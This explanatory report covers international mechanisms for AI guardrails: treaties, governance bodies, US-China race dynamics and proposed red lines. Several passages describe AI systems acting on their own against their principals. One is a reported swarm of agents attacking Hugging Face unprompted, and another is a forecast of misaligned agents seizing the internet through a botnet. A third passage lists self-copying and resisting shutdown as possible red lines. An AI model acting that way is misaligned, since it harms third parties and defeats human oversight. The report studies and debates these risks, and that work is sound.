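# Transnational Mechanisms for AI Guardrails and Their Relation to Multilateral Institutions

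## What guardrails and transnational mechanisms are

An AI guardrail is a limit on what an artificial intelligence system may do, or on how people may build or release one, together with some means of making the limit hold. A transnational mechanism is an arrangement through which states, regulators, companies or experts set, check or enforce rules across borders. Over the past decade, researchers, governments and AI companies have proposed many schemes that combine the two. Some would do little more than set a common list of forbidden uses, while others would create a world inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) counted forty-nine proposals for new international AI bodies and found most of them vague about the features such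 a body would need.

The schemes mostly concern frontier models, general-purpose systems that are among the most capable yet built. A few companies train these models, and people use them nearly everywhere.

### One rule in four forms

Engineers often use "guardrail" for the filter that stops a chatbot from answering a dangerous question. In debates about international rules, the word usually also implies that somebody other than the developer polices the limit. Bremmer and Suleyman, whose proposal for a US–China regime Maas and Villalobos discuss, hope for "guardrails proposed and policed by a third party". For example, a developer could use its own filter to apply a rule that AI systems must give no help with biological weapons, but a guardrail in the international sense would usually also need an outside party to police that rule.

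As an ethical principle, the rule against helping people make weapons is a sentence in a declaration. Nearly everybody can agree to it, partly because it leaves open what counts as help, who has to act, and what happens if they don't. What counts as help is hard to define because the same information can have different uses. An explanation of how viruses spread, for example, helps a weapon-maker a little and a medical student a lot.

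A technical standard can define how to test a model and judge the results. For example, it might specify a set of questions about laboratory work, how to put them to the model, what expertise graders need, and the score above which the model's help counts as meaningful. Two laboratories that follow the standard should then reach roughly the same conclusion about the same model. Following the standard is voluntary unless a law, contract or customer requires it.

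A developer builds a safety feature by training the model to refuse certain questions or by running a second program that blocks the answers. This stops answers from reaching users, which a declaration cannot do. But the developer can loosen the filter for a paying customer or leave it out of the next release. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone who downloads them can try to train the refusals away.

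A guardrail might bar developers from releasing a model that scores above the standard's limit, require an outside assessor to run the test, and allow a regulator to block the release. The principle gives the reason for the rule, the standard provides the measure, and the safety feature is the usual way of complying. With the guardrail in place, the developer can no longer drop the limit by its own decision. Guardrails vary in how much they restrict developers. A company that promises to keep a filter and lets an auditor publish the results has given up some of its freedom. A statute that no agency enforces restrains developers hardly more than a declaration would.

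Two kinds of guardrail recur in the proposals. A red line forbids a use or behaviour, such as an AI system designing a pathogen for a weapon, whatever the benefit. A threshold is a measurable level of computing power, capability or harm above which extra duties apply. For example, a rule might require any model that beats trained virologists on a set test to pass an outside assessment before release. A developer who crosses a threshold can still go ahead after meeting these duties.

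### Whose rule it is

Rules also differ in who makes them and whom they reach. A national rule applies inside one country. One example is Russia's AI law, which has been in force since 1 September 2026, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). An extraterritorial rule is a national or EU rule with effects abroad, such as American export controls on AI chips, which restrict what buyers in other countries can obtain.

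Bilateral rules bind two states. Several AI proposals cite the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* describes the American–Chinese AI dialogue of September 2026 as an effort to erect guardrails, but the dialogue is so far a channel for talks. Multilateral rules come from many states together, usually through a treaty or a standing body such as the United Nations. Supranational rules come from a body that states have given the power to make laws that bind them. The European Union is the main example. Its AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies in all 27 member states without a separate vote in each parliament.

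"Transnational" is the broadest of these terms, covering both treaties between governments and arrangements in which governments play little part. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, for instance, is a group of companies that screen orders for made-to-order DNA so that nobody can simply buy the genes of a dangerous pathogen.

### Soft law, treaty law and how a treaty comes to bind

Soft law consists of written commitments without legal force. A government that breaks one may damage its reputation, but no court can enforce the commitment. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of a paper on AI governance bodies places the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in this category. Soft law can still change conduct. Maas and Villalobos describe how it can fill the gap when formal negotiations stall, and list the gene synthesis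 consortium among the more successful cases.

Treaties bind the states that consent to them, and consent takes several steps, which can be months apart. The Council of Europe, for example, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The Council is an organisation of 46 European countries, separate from the EU, that promotes democracy, human rights and the rule of law (Brown, 2024, *New Council of Europe framework convention on Artificial Intelligence and human rights*). The Council of Europe (2026) describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with those values.

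Signing a treaty is the first step. It signals support and carries one legal duty. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

Ratification is the formal consent to be bound, and each country or union has its own procedure for giving it:

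- The European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported, before the EU ratified on 15 May 2026.
- In Britain the government first lays a treaty before both Houses of Parliament, a step that Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention* sets out.
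- China's legislature, through its Standing Committee, voted on 6 November 2026 to ratify a different treaty, the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) carried the decision.
- Russia accepted the WAICO agreement by government decree. Klerk.ru gives 26 November 2026 as the effective date of both the decree and the agreement, so the date may belong to the decree alone.

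A treaty also needs enough ratifications to enter into force. According to the Council of Europe, its AI convention needs five, at least three of them from Council member states. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. In October 2026, the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database showed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. Because the EU is not a member of the Council, its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Four more were needed, at least three of them from Council members such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. If all four had arrived in the first days of December 2026, the convention would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

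The last step is national legislation. A treaty binds states, and in many legal systems it binds companies only once parliament turns it into domestic law. The AI convention gives its parties unusual freedom in this step. Each must address the risks from private companies but may choose how, and their declarations in the Dutch government's Treaty Database differ. The EU will apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, Norway will apply the convention's own principles and obligations to them, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".

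Treaty form is therefore a poor guide to strictness, and a soft-law text with exact tests could constrain a developer more than a treaty of this kind. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for most private activity and for national security to limit the convention's effect. Doughty Street Chambers finds its language closer to encouragement than to precise legal rights. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, as reported by Portfolio, calls it "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but for now mostly a signal. He argues that governments gain reputation by signing but have reasons to put off ratifying, which takes parliamentary time, legal review and perhaps new laws. Entry into force would also start a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of member governments that could not punish them but would interpret the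 text and monitor how they carry it out.

### Five approaches to international AI governance

Not everyone who wants cross-border rules wants a new organisation. Maas and Villalobos distinguish five approaches.

1. Rely on the laws of powerful jurisdictions and on their effects elsewhere. Scholars speak of a "Brussels Effect" when companies follow EU rules worldwide, often because one version of a product costs less than two. On biological weapons, the EU could bar models that fail a test and hope that developers fix them for everybody.
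2. Apply existing international law as it stands. Supporters argue that human rights law, the law of war and the rules on state responsibility already cover AI. They could say that the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop such weapons or help others to do so, already forbids them to do it with a chatbot.
3. Adapt existing institutions. Proposals include a committee on AI within the G20 group of large economies and a wider mandate for the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical technology.
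4. Create new institutions on an existing pattern, such as an "IAEA for AI".
5. Create institutions of a kind that has not existed before. "Regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and AI companies buy their services, are an example.

Maas and Villalobos focus on new institutions modelled on existing ones, and to a lesser extent on novel designs, because they think a new body might suit advanced AI better. They also warn that states have come to prefer extending existing institutions to founding new ones, and that American policy has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements. Later events support this warning only in part. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding WAICO, as Gokce reported in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026), so governments will evidently still create an AI organisation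 by treaty. But the functions listed in Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026), such as aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source software, are cooperative, and none gives WAICO the power to restrict AI systems.

### Seven models, sorted by function

Within the proposals for new bodies, Maas and Villalobos find seven models. They sort them by what the institution is for.

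1. Scientific consensus-building. The body establishes what experts agree on and leaves the response to governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. Critics reply that nearly two decades of international assessments came before the IPCC, and that experts agree far less about some AI risks.
2. Political consensus-building and norm-setting. Governments negotiate a common position, often as soft law, in forums such as the G7 or the yearly UN climate conferences. Wide membership tends to produce weak agreements, while narrow membership leaves out countries, China above all, whose absence may defeat the purpose.
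3. Coordination of policy and regulation. The body aligns national rules or helps states to apply them. The International Civil Aviation Organization is a common example.
4. Enforcement of standards or restrictions. The tools here include bans, licences, export-control lists and inspections, and the IAEA is the usual model. Much of the criticism attacks the comparison itself, on the ground that inspectors cannot safeguard software as they safeguard uranium.
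5. Stabilisation and emergency response. The body gives early warning and coordinates the reaction to an accident. Critics doubt that an international body could act fast enough once a dangerous system is already in use.
6. International joint research, on the lines of the particle-physics laboratory CERN. Some versions would give the joint project a monopoly on the most dangerous work.
7. Distribution of benefits and access, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does for poorer countries. A body that spreads the technology may also spread its dangers.

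Each model in this list is a type of function, and one organisation can combine several. Maas and Villalobos suggest, for example, an "integrated regulator" that both coordinates rules and monitors compliance. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho and colleagues also start from functions. They list what needs doing internationally, then group the tasks that support one another into four institutional models. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* separates functions from institutions more sharply, treating red lines, safety standards, emergency response and compliance as individual building blocks and "institutional arrangements" as another.

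### Splitting the work

A guardrail that crosses borders needs people to do five jobs: set the rule, assess what AI systems can do, verify compliance using evidence other than a party's own word, enforce the rule against those who break it, and respond when something goes wrong. Different organisations can do different jobs. For the rule on biological weapons, a standards body could write the test and an AI security institute, a government body that tests advanced models, could run it. Foreign experts could confirm the result, a national regulator could block the release, and a network of officials could pass on warnings.

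Existing proposals divide the work differently. Trager and colleagues, as Maas and Villalobos summarise them, would leave the supervision of companies to domestic regulators and have an international body certify each jurisdiction's system, with trade barriers against jurisdictions that fail. Gutierrez would give more of the work to a single institution, with a forum of member states, a secretariat that issues alerts about dangerous systems, and an arbitration board for complaints. An international body could also acquire its powers in stages, as the IAEA did. It began work in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took the lead on non-proliferation with the treaty of 1968 and gained stronger inspection powers in 1997.

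Dividing the jobs among several bodies lets governments start with what already exists, and a state can accept shared testing without accepting foreign inspectors. The weak points are where one body hands work to another. For example, a worrying test result does not stop a release unless a regulator has the legal power to act on it. A single body has fewer handovers, but its founders must settle far more at the outset, including the questions they agree on least.

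### The bodies that recur

The organisations now active on AI divide the work among themselves, though nobody planned this. Scholars call such a set of overlapping institutions, with none in charge of the others, a "regime complex". Most of the bodies in the table publish assessments, norms or standards, and none can fine a developer or stop a release. WAICO had grown to 38 founding states by November 2026, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC write AI standards through a joint sub-committee whose members include Germany, Egypt, Brazil, Canada and India, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024).

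| Body | Members | Legal force | What it does on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts who serve as individuals | None | Assesses the evidence on risks and benefits |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states, with other participants | None | Brings governments together to discuss AI rules |
| OECD | Mostly high-income countries | Soft law | Publishes AI principles and compares national policies |
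| G7 | Seven industrial democracies, with the EU taking part | Soft law | Issues guidance for developers through its Hiroshima Process |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; others may join its AI convention | Treaty law, once the convention enters into force | Sets human rights duties for states' use and oversight of AI |
| Network of AI security institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch in 2024 | None | Compares testing methods and runs joint tests |
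| WAICO | 38 founding states | A treaty founds it; its stated functions are cooperative | Aligns technical standards and shares technology |
| ISO | National standards bodies | Voluntary, unless a law or contract adopts the standard | Writes AI standards jointly with the IEC |
| IEC | National committees | Voluntary, on the same terms | Writes AI standards jointly with ISO |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Nearly all states, plus companies and universities | Voluntary for its AI standards | Writes standards for AI in communications networks |

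## The argument for rules that cross borders, and its critics

The case for cross-border rules on AI rests on four premises:

1. AI can do harm outside the country where a company builds it.
2. States that act alone regulate too little, because each fears falling behind.
3. One country's laws leave gaps, even when they reach abroad.
4. A joint mechanism would do better than separate national rules.

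Critics tend to attack only one or two parts of the argument for cross-border rules. The White House, for example, wants the whole world to use American AI but expects that an international body would govern AI badly.

### Who is asking, and for what

By early 2024 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had called for a new international AI body modeled on existing ones such as the IPCC and the IAEA, according to Roberts, Hine and colleagues' *Global AI governance* (2024). So far the UN has created an expert panel, which is closer to the IPCC than to the IAEA. Guterres announced its formation in February 2026, according to an AFP report carried by TheNigeriaLawyer.

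In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the AI companies made a narrower request in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of building better ones. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not request a pause, only the means to slow down if that becomes necessary. OpenAI replied that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

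The signatories, who include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, disagree about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several of their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, would like the companies to start designing the tools themselves before the government steps in. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but only weak evidence that they want a treaty.

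Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an international standards body to help set protocols for new models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. In a policy report responding to the employees' letter, the think tank IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them.

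The most detailed plan comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies. Two developments persuaded Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that progress had to slow. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without anybody asking them to. He proposes three steps:

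- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
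- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and compliance can be verified.

The last step has four levels, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Amodei himself thinks a global pause "unlikely", as TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* noted. In November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His concrete proposals there concern American legislation and include a speed limit to stop AI systems from taking over the improvement of AI entirely. He wants the US to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

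### Harm that crosses borders

Some AI harm has already crossed borders. Oweke's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* describes cancer-detection systems trained on data from patients in rich countries. The systems misdiagnose people in poorer countries, whose skin tones and disease profiles were missing from the data.

The obvious objection is that when a hospital buys such a system, its country's health ministry could refuse it. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, makes the point more generally in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), arguing that AI governance must serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". Oweke partly agrees, since he expects AI's effects in most countries to depend on how systems fit into existing social and legal institutions. Roberts and colleagues also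 see AI as a set of loosely connected problems, some of which need little coordination.

The objection works for harms that a country can stop at its border, but no health ministry can keep out an engineered virus or a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is a forecast, and by his own account the Hugging Face attack did little economic damage and hurt nobody.

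The premise is strongest for a few severe dangers, where the evidence is mostly about what could happen. It gives much less support to common rules for hospital software. A poorer country that lacks the staff to test such software might gain more from access to other countries' test results than from an international limit on developers.

### Fear of falling behind

Roberts and colleagues write that governments treat AI as a source of economic and military advantage, and that some industry figures have used talk of an "arms race" to ask for more funding and less domestic regulation. If guardrails slow a country down, its government has a reason to go without them.

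But some guardrails may not slow a country down. Kratsios names a lack of public trust and a lack of regulatory clarity as the two main obstacles to AI adoption in America, and he supports rules to protect children and intellectual property. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices because job candidates prefer careful employers. The EU passed its AI Act without waiting for other governments.

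These examples mostly concern rules that make a product easier to trust. A rule that holds back a company's best model for six months is different, because a rival can use that time to gain an advantage. Amodei thinks commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and he wants legislation as well as good examples. The EU also has less of a lead to protect. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the EU's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 5 percent, compared with roughly 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China.

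A simple game shows why a burdensome guardrail is hard to adopt alone. Suppose the United States and China each choose either to guard, by holding their developers to strict limits, or to race. Each gets 3 if both guard and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The table lists the American payoff first.

| | China guards | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US guards** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
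| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China guards, the US gets 4 points by racing and 3 by guarding. If China races, the US gets 1 by racing and 0 by guarding. Racing is better by one point in both cases, so the US races whatever it expects China to do. China reasons the same way, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both get 1 point when they could have had 3.

Promises do not help here, because even if China convinced the Americans that it would guard, they would still prefer the 4 points from cheating to the 3 from guarding. An agreement needs a penalty that removes this one-point gain. If inspectors catch only half of all cheats, the penalty must be more than 2 points for the expected penalty to exceed the gain.

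Repeated interaction can have some of the same effect. A side that cheats ends up worse off if it gains a point this year but loses two in every later year because the other side goes back to racing. This deterrent fails if the first violation wins the race for good, because the other side then has no later chance to punish it.

If the payoff for guarding together rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, each side wants to do whatever the other does. When China guards, the US gets 5 by guarding and 4 by racing, so it guards. When China races, the US still gets 1 by racing and 0 by guarding, so it races. Mutual guarding and mutual racing are both stable once they start, because neither side gains by switching alone.

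The outcome depends on how likely each government thinks the other is to guard, a probability we can call *p*. Guarding yields 5*p* on average, and racing yields 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, so guarding is better when *p* is more than one half. Reassurance alone can therefore hold the agreement, without the threat of a penalty, if it makes each government more confident than not that the other is guarding. In the original game, guarding yielded only 3*p*, always one point less than racing, so no amount of confidence could make it the better choice.

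Fear of a shared disaster can change the game in the same way. If racing alone might produce an AI system that nobody controls, its payoff might be 2 instead of 4. With a payoff of 3 for guarding together, guarding is again the better choice when *p* is above one half.

### Which game the US and China are in

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the two countries face this kind of cooperative game, which they call a trust dilemma, in a race to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly all economically relevant work. They reason that racing makes strategic sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that in that case the dangers of war and of losing control of the AI are also at their highest.

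Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make the answer depend on the numbers. In their model racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe ruins both states. They then vary the gap in capability between the two, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. Four situations result:

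- **Safe Harmony.** Both states fear catastrophe so much that each pauses in its own interest.
- **Preemption.** Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than disaster. This is most likely when they are nearly level. It includes the prisoner's dilemma.
- **Trust.** Both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears pausing alone. This corresponds to the game with a payoff of 5.
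- **Subversion.** The leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

In the model, a smaller prize for the winner, moderate uncertainty about whether the prize exists, and a greater fear of losing control all leave more room for a stable pause. Roussel and colleagues think this fear is growing. They cite a 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which gathered over 30,000 signatures, and polls in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But these figures describe scientists and the American public, while the model is about what governments want. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter. Roussel and colleagues also concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present.

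*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a more pessimistic model, in which states may race even when each expects racing to leave it worse off, because coming first is still less bad than coming second. A voluntary pause is unlikely to work because it does not change the payoffs.

The two governments' public statements mostly fit the gloomier picture. After his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed that it led China by at least a year and accused the Chinese of wanting to stop American progress, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The New Indian Express points out that in Roussel and colleagues' model, this belief sets the winner's advantage at its maximum,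 which leaves the least room for agreement.

Amodei also wants to keep the lead "as large as possible", but he would use it to allow time for safety work. To protect the lead, he supports limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. The New Indian Express objects that Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, and that a chip shortage does not increase that fear. This is a fair criticism, though chip controls could also keep the two countries from drawing level, when the temptation to race is strongest in the model.

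Chinese reactions to Amodei's plan have been hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, calling the plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share offering just days before an earlier call for a slowdown. These reactions are evidence of distrust, but distrust leads to racing in both versions of the game. To tell which version applies, we would need to know whether either government would keep to a limit if it were sure that the other was doing so.

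The United States and China can probably cooperate on some AI rules. In November 2024 they agreed that decisions about nuclear weapons should not pass to AI, according to The Korea Times. Neither has much to gain by breaking that promise while the other keeps it. In September 2026 they also agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November. A shared ban on AI help with bioweapons could work in the same way, since a pathogen can spread and kill citizens of the state that released it.

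Limits on frontier models are harder, and much depends on whether racing alone really has a payoff of 4. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in models would lead to military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If he is right, both governments may be treating a trust game as a prisoner's dilemma. But they act on the payoffs they believe in, so for now an agreement on frontier models would probably need penalties as well as reassurance.

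### The reach of one country's laws

The strongest reason to think national laws might be enough is that so few countries matter to frontier AI development. The United States has three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, so it could constrain most frontier development with a single statute. Its orders already have effects abroad. In 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*.

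But the same order shows a weakness of relying on one country's law. The department cited American national security, and foreign users had no say. A government that can apply its law abroad will mostly do so for its own purposes. American export controls can also deny a Chinese laboratory chips, but American law cannot dictate how it tests the models it trains with the chips it has.

Countries' approaches to AI also differ widely. Oweke contrasts Singapore's voluntary frameworks and testing tools with Brazil's draft law, which would regulate by level of risk, and India's non-binding guidelines. He worries that when a system built in one country harms people in another, the countries have no shared rules on who is responsible. Companies measure danger differently as well. The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but these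 thresholds have no common benchmark.

National laws leave gaps, but Roberts and colleagues suggest that agreement between China, the EU and the US may be enough to reduce the key risks, leaving aside the question of legitimacy. They are less hopeful that the three will agree, because the EU favours new regulation, the US is more laissez-faire, and China combines industry self-discipline with targeted rules.

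### Whether joint rules would do better

Even if separate national rules are inadequate, joint rules could be worse. Non-binding joint rules have a poor record. Every G20 member supports the principle of fairness, but Roberts and colleagues point out that members apply it differently. The EU took it to require bans on facial recognition, while China permits systems that recognise ethnicity, in the name of social stability. Roberts and colleagues also found that fewer than a quarter of the states that adopted the 2021 AI ethics recommendation of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had worked with the agency to put the policy tools into practice.

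Binding rules need verification, and The New Indian Express doubts that anyone could verify Amodei's speed limit on AI development. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other states could not detect them from a distance, and a data centre training a successor model looks much like one answering users' questions. This is a serious objection to limits on the pace of development, but it has less force against rules on released models, which outsiders can test.

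The American government objects to cross-border AI rules altogether. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He warned other countries against joining efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy, and that central control in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely.

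American conduct has been less absolute than this. At the same summit, the United States and China both endorsed the Delhi Declaration, although the United States had refused to join the Paris summit's statement a year earlier. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that Kratsios accepted the need for regulatory frameworks at home. Seven months after the summit, Trump agreed to the incident channel with Xi. The administration evidently objects most to standing bodies with authority over Americans, and much less to declarations and bilateral deals. It could therefore more easily accept a proposal such as IFP's, for guidelines negotiated directly with China, than an IAEA for AI.

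Another argument for Kratsios's preference for local rules is that nobody yet knows which AI rules work. If Singapore relies on voluntary testing while Brazil legislates, other governments can copy whichever approach works better. Any mistake in a single world rule would apply everywhere. Supporters of cross-border rules can reply that an experiment should put only the experimenter at risk. A country with lax rules on medical chatbots mainly endangers its own patients, but one that lets developers release a model that helps people make pathogens endangers everyone. This suggests a common minimum standard for dangers that cross borders and national variation for the rest. Countries would still need comparable tests and incident reports to learn much from one another.

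Critics on both left and right suspect that joint rules would mostly serve the leading companies. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb compliance costs and shape common standards more easily than newcomers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants more regulation and agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom, but objects to letting the leading company set the pace for everyone. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express replies by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued some fifty years ago that industries usually acquire their own regulation, which suggests that leaders who ask for rules may expect to benefit from them.

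Thresholds partly address this complaint, because a high one exempts small companies. But a company trying to reach the frontier takes on the extra duties just as it becomes a serious rival. A limit on the rate of progress is even harder to defend against this complaint, since it tends to preserve the ranking that exists when it begins. Amodei even presents this as a benefit, arguing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His commercial interest does not make him wrong about the danger, but it is a good reason for people outside the leading companies to write the limits.

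The worry about central power depends on what the mechanism covers. The Blaze fears that a multinational regime would import foreign restrictions on what AI systems may say, and that the U.S. Constitution would not bind the officials who wrote them. A body with a general mandate over AI could well move in that direction. A ban on help with bioweapons also restricts what a model may say, but it gives officials far less room to restrict political speech. Roberts and colleagues would avoid a central authority and instead strengthen the existing bodies and the links between them. This would make it harder for any one institution to seize control, but no institution would have the power to make the United States or China stop.

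## What the rules would say

A government that rejects a world AI authority may still accept a particular rule, as the United States and China did on nuclear launch decisions. The wording of such a rule matters a great deal, because international rules on AI can take four forms that differ in what counts as a breach and how early anyone could notice one. The table applies all four to the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons.

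| Kind of rule | Example | What a breach is | Who could observe it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use | Nobody may use AI to design a pathogen for a weapon | A person or state uses a system for that purpose | Police, intelligence services, colleagues who talk | Often only after a raid or an attack |
| Ban on a behaviour | No AI system may help to design such a pathogen | A system gives the help, whoever asks | Testers, the developer through its logs, the user | In a test, or when the system answers |
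| Threshold | A model that beats trained virologists on a set test needs an outside assessment | The developer crosses the level and skips the duty | The developer and whoever runs the test | Once there is a model to test |
| Duty of process | Every developer must test its frontier models for biological risk before release | The developer releases an untested model | Anyone who sees the release and looks for the results | On the day of release |

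Bans on uses apply to governments as well as companies, but governments can hide what they do. Chinese inspectors, for example, cannot enter an American command centre to check whether a person or an AI system decides on a launch. These bans also do not restrict developers. If a company sells a general-purpose model and a customer turns it into a weapons adviser, only the customer has broken the rule.

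A ban on a behaviour requires the developer to build a system that refuses. But tests cover only a tiny sample of what users might ask, so no developer can show that a large model will never show that behaviour. If the ban were read literally, a company would break the law whenever someone tricked its model, even once.

Rules that require developers to follow a process are the easiest to check but give the least assurance of safety. Unless the rules also set a failing score, a developer can run every required test, publish the results and release a model that later helps someone make a weapon without breaking them.

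### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known request for outright bans is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. It asks governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the campaign.

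More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, and the number has since passed 300. They include 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Signatories from companies that the rules would bind include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. The Chinese signatories include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the AI company Z.ai. The heads of state on the list, such as Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, have left office, and most of the serving politicians are legislators.

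The call does not choose any red lines. Its organisers leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats, but they suggest banning some uses and behaviours of AI. The uses are giving AI authority over nuclear launches, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and mass surveillance. The behaviours are helping to make weapons of mass destruction, self-copying without permission, and operating in a way that prevents people from shutting a system down immediately after losing control of it.

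The organisers kept the text vague partly to win signatures. They also chose not to centre it on human extinction, because most of the heads of state and organisations would then have refused to sign. The coalition is broad enough to put the subject on the agenda, but its members have not yet agreed to any rule.

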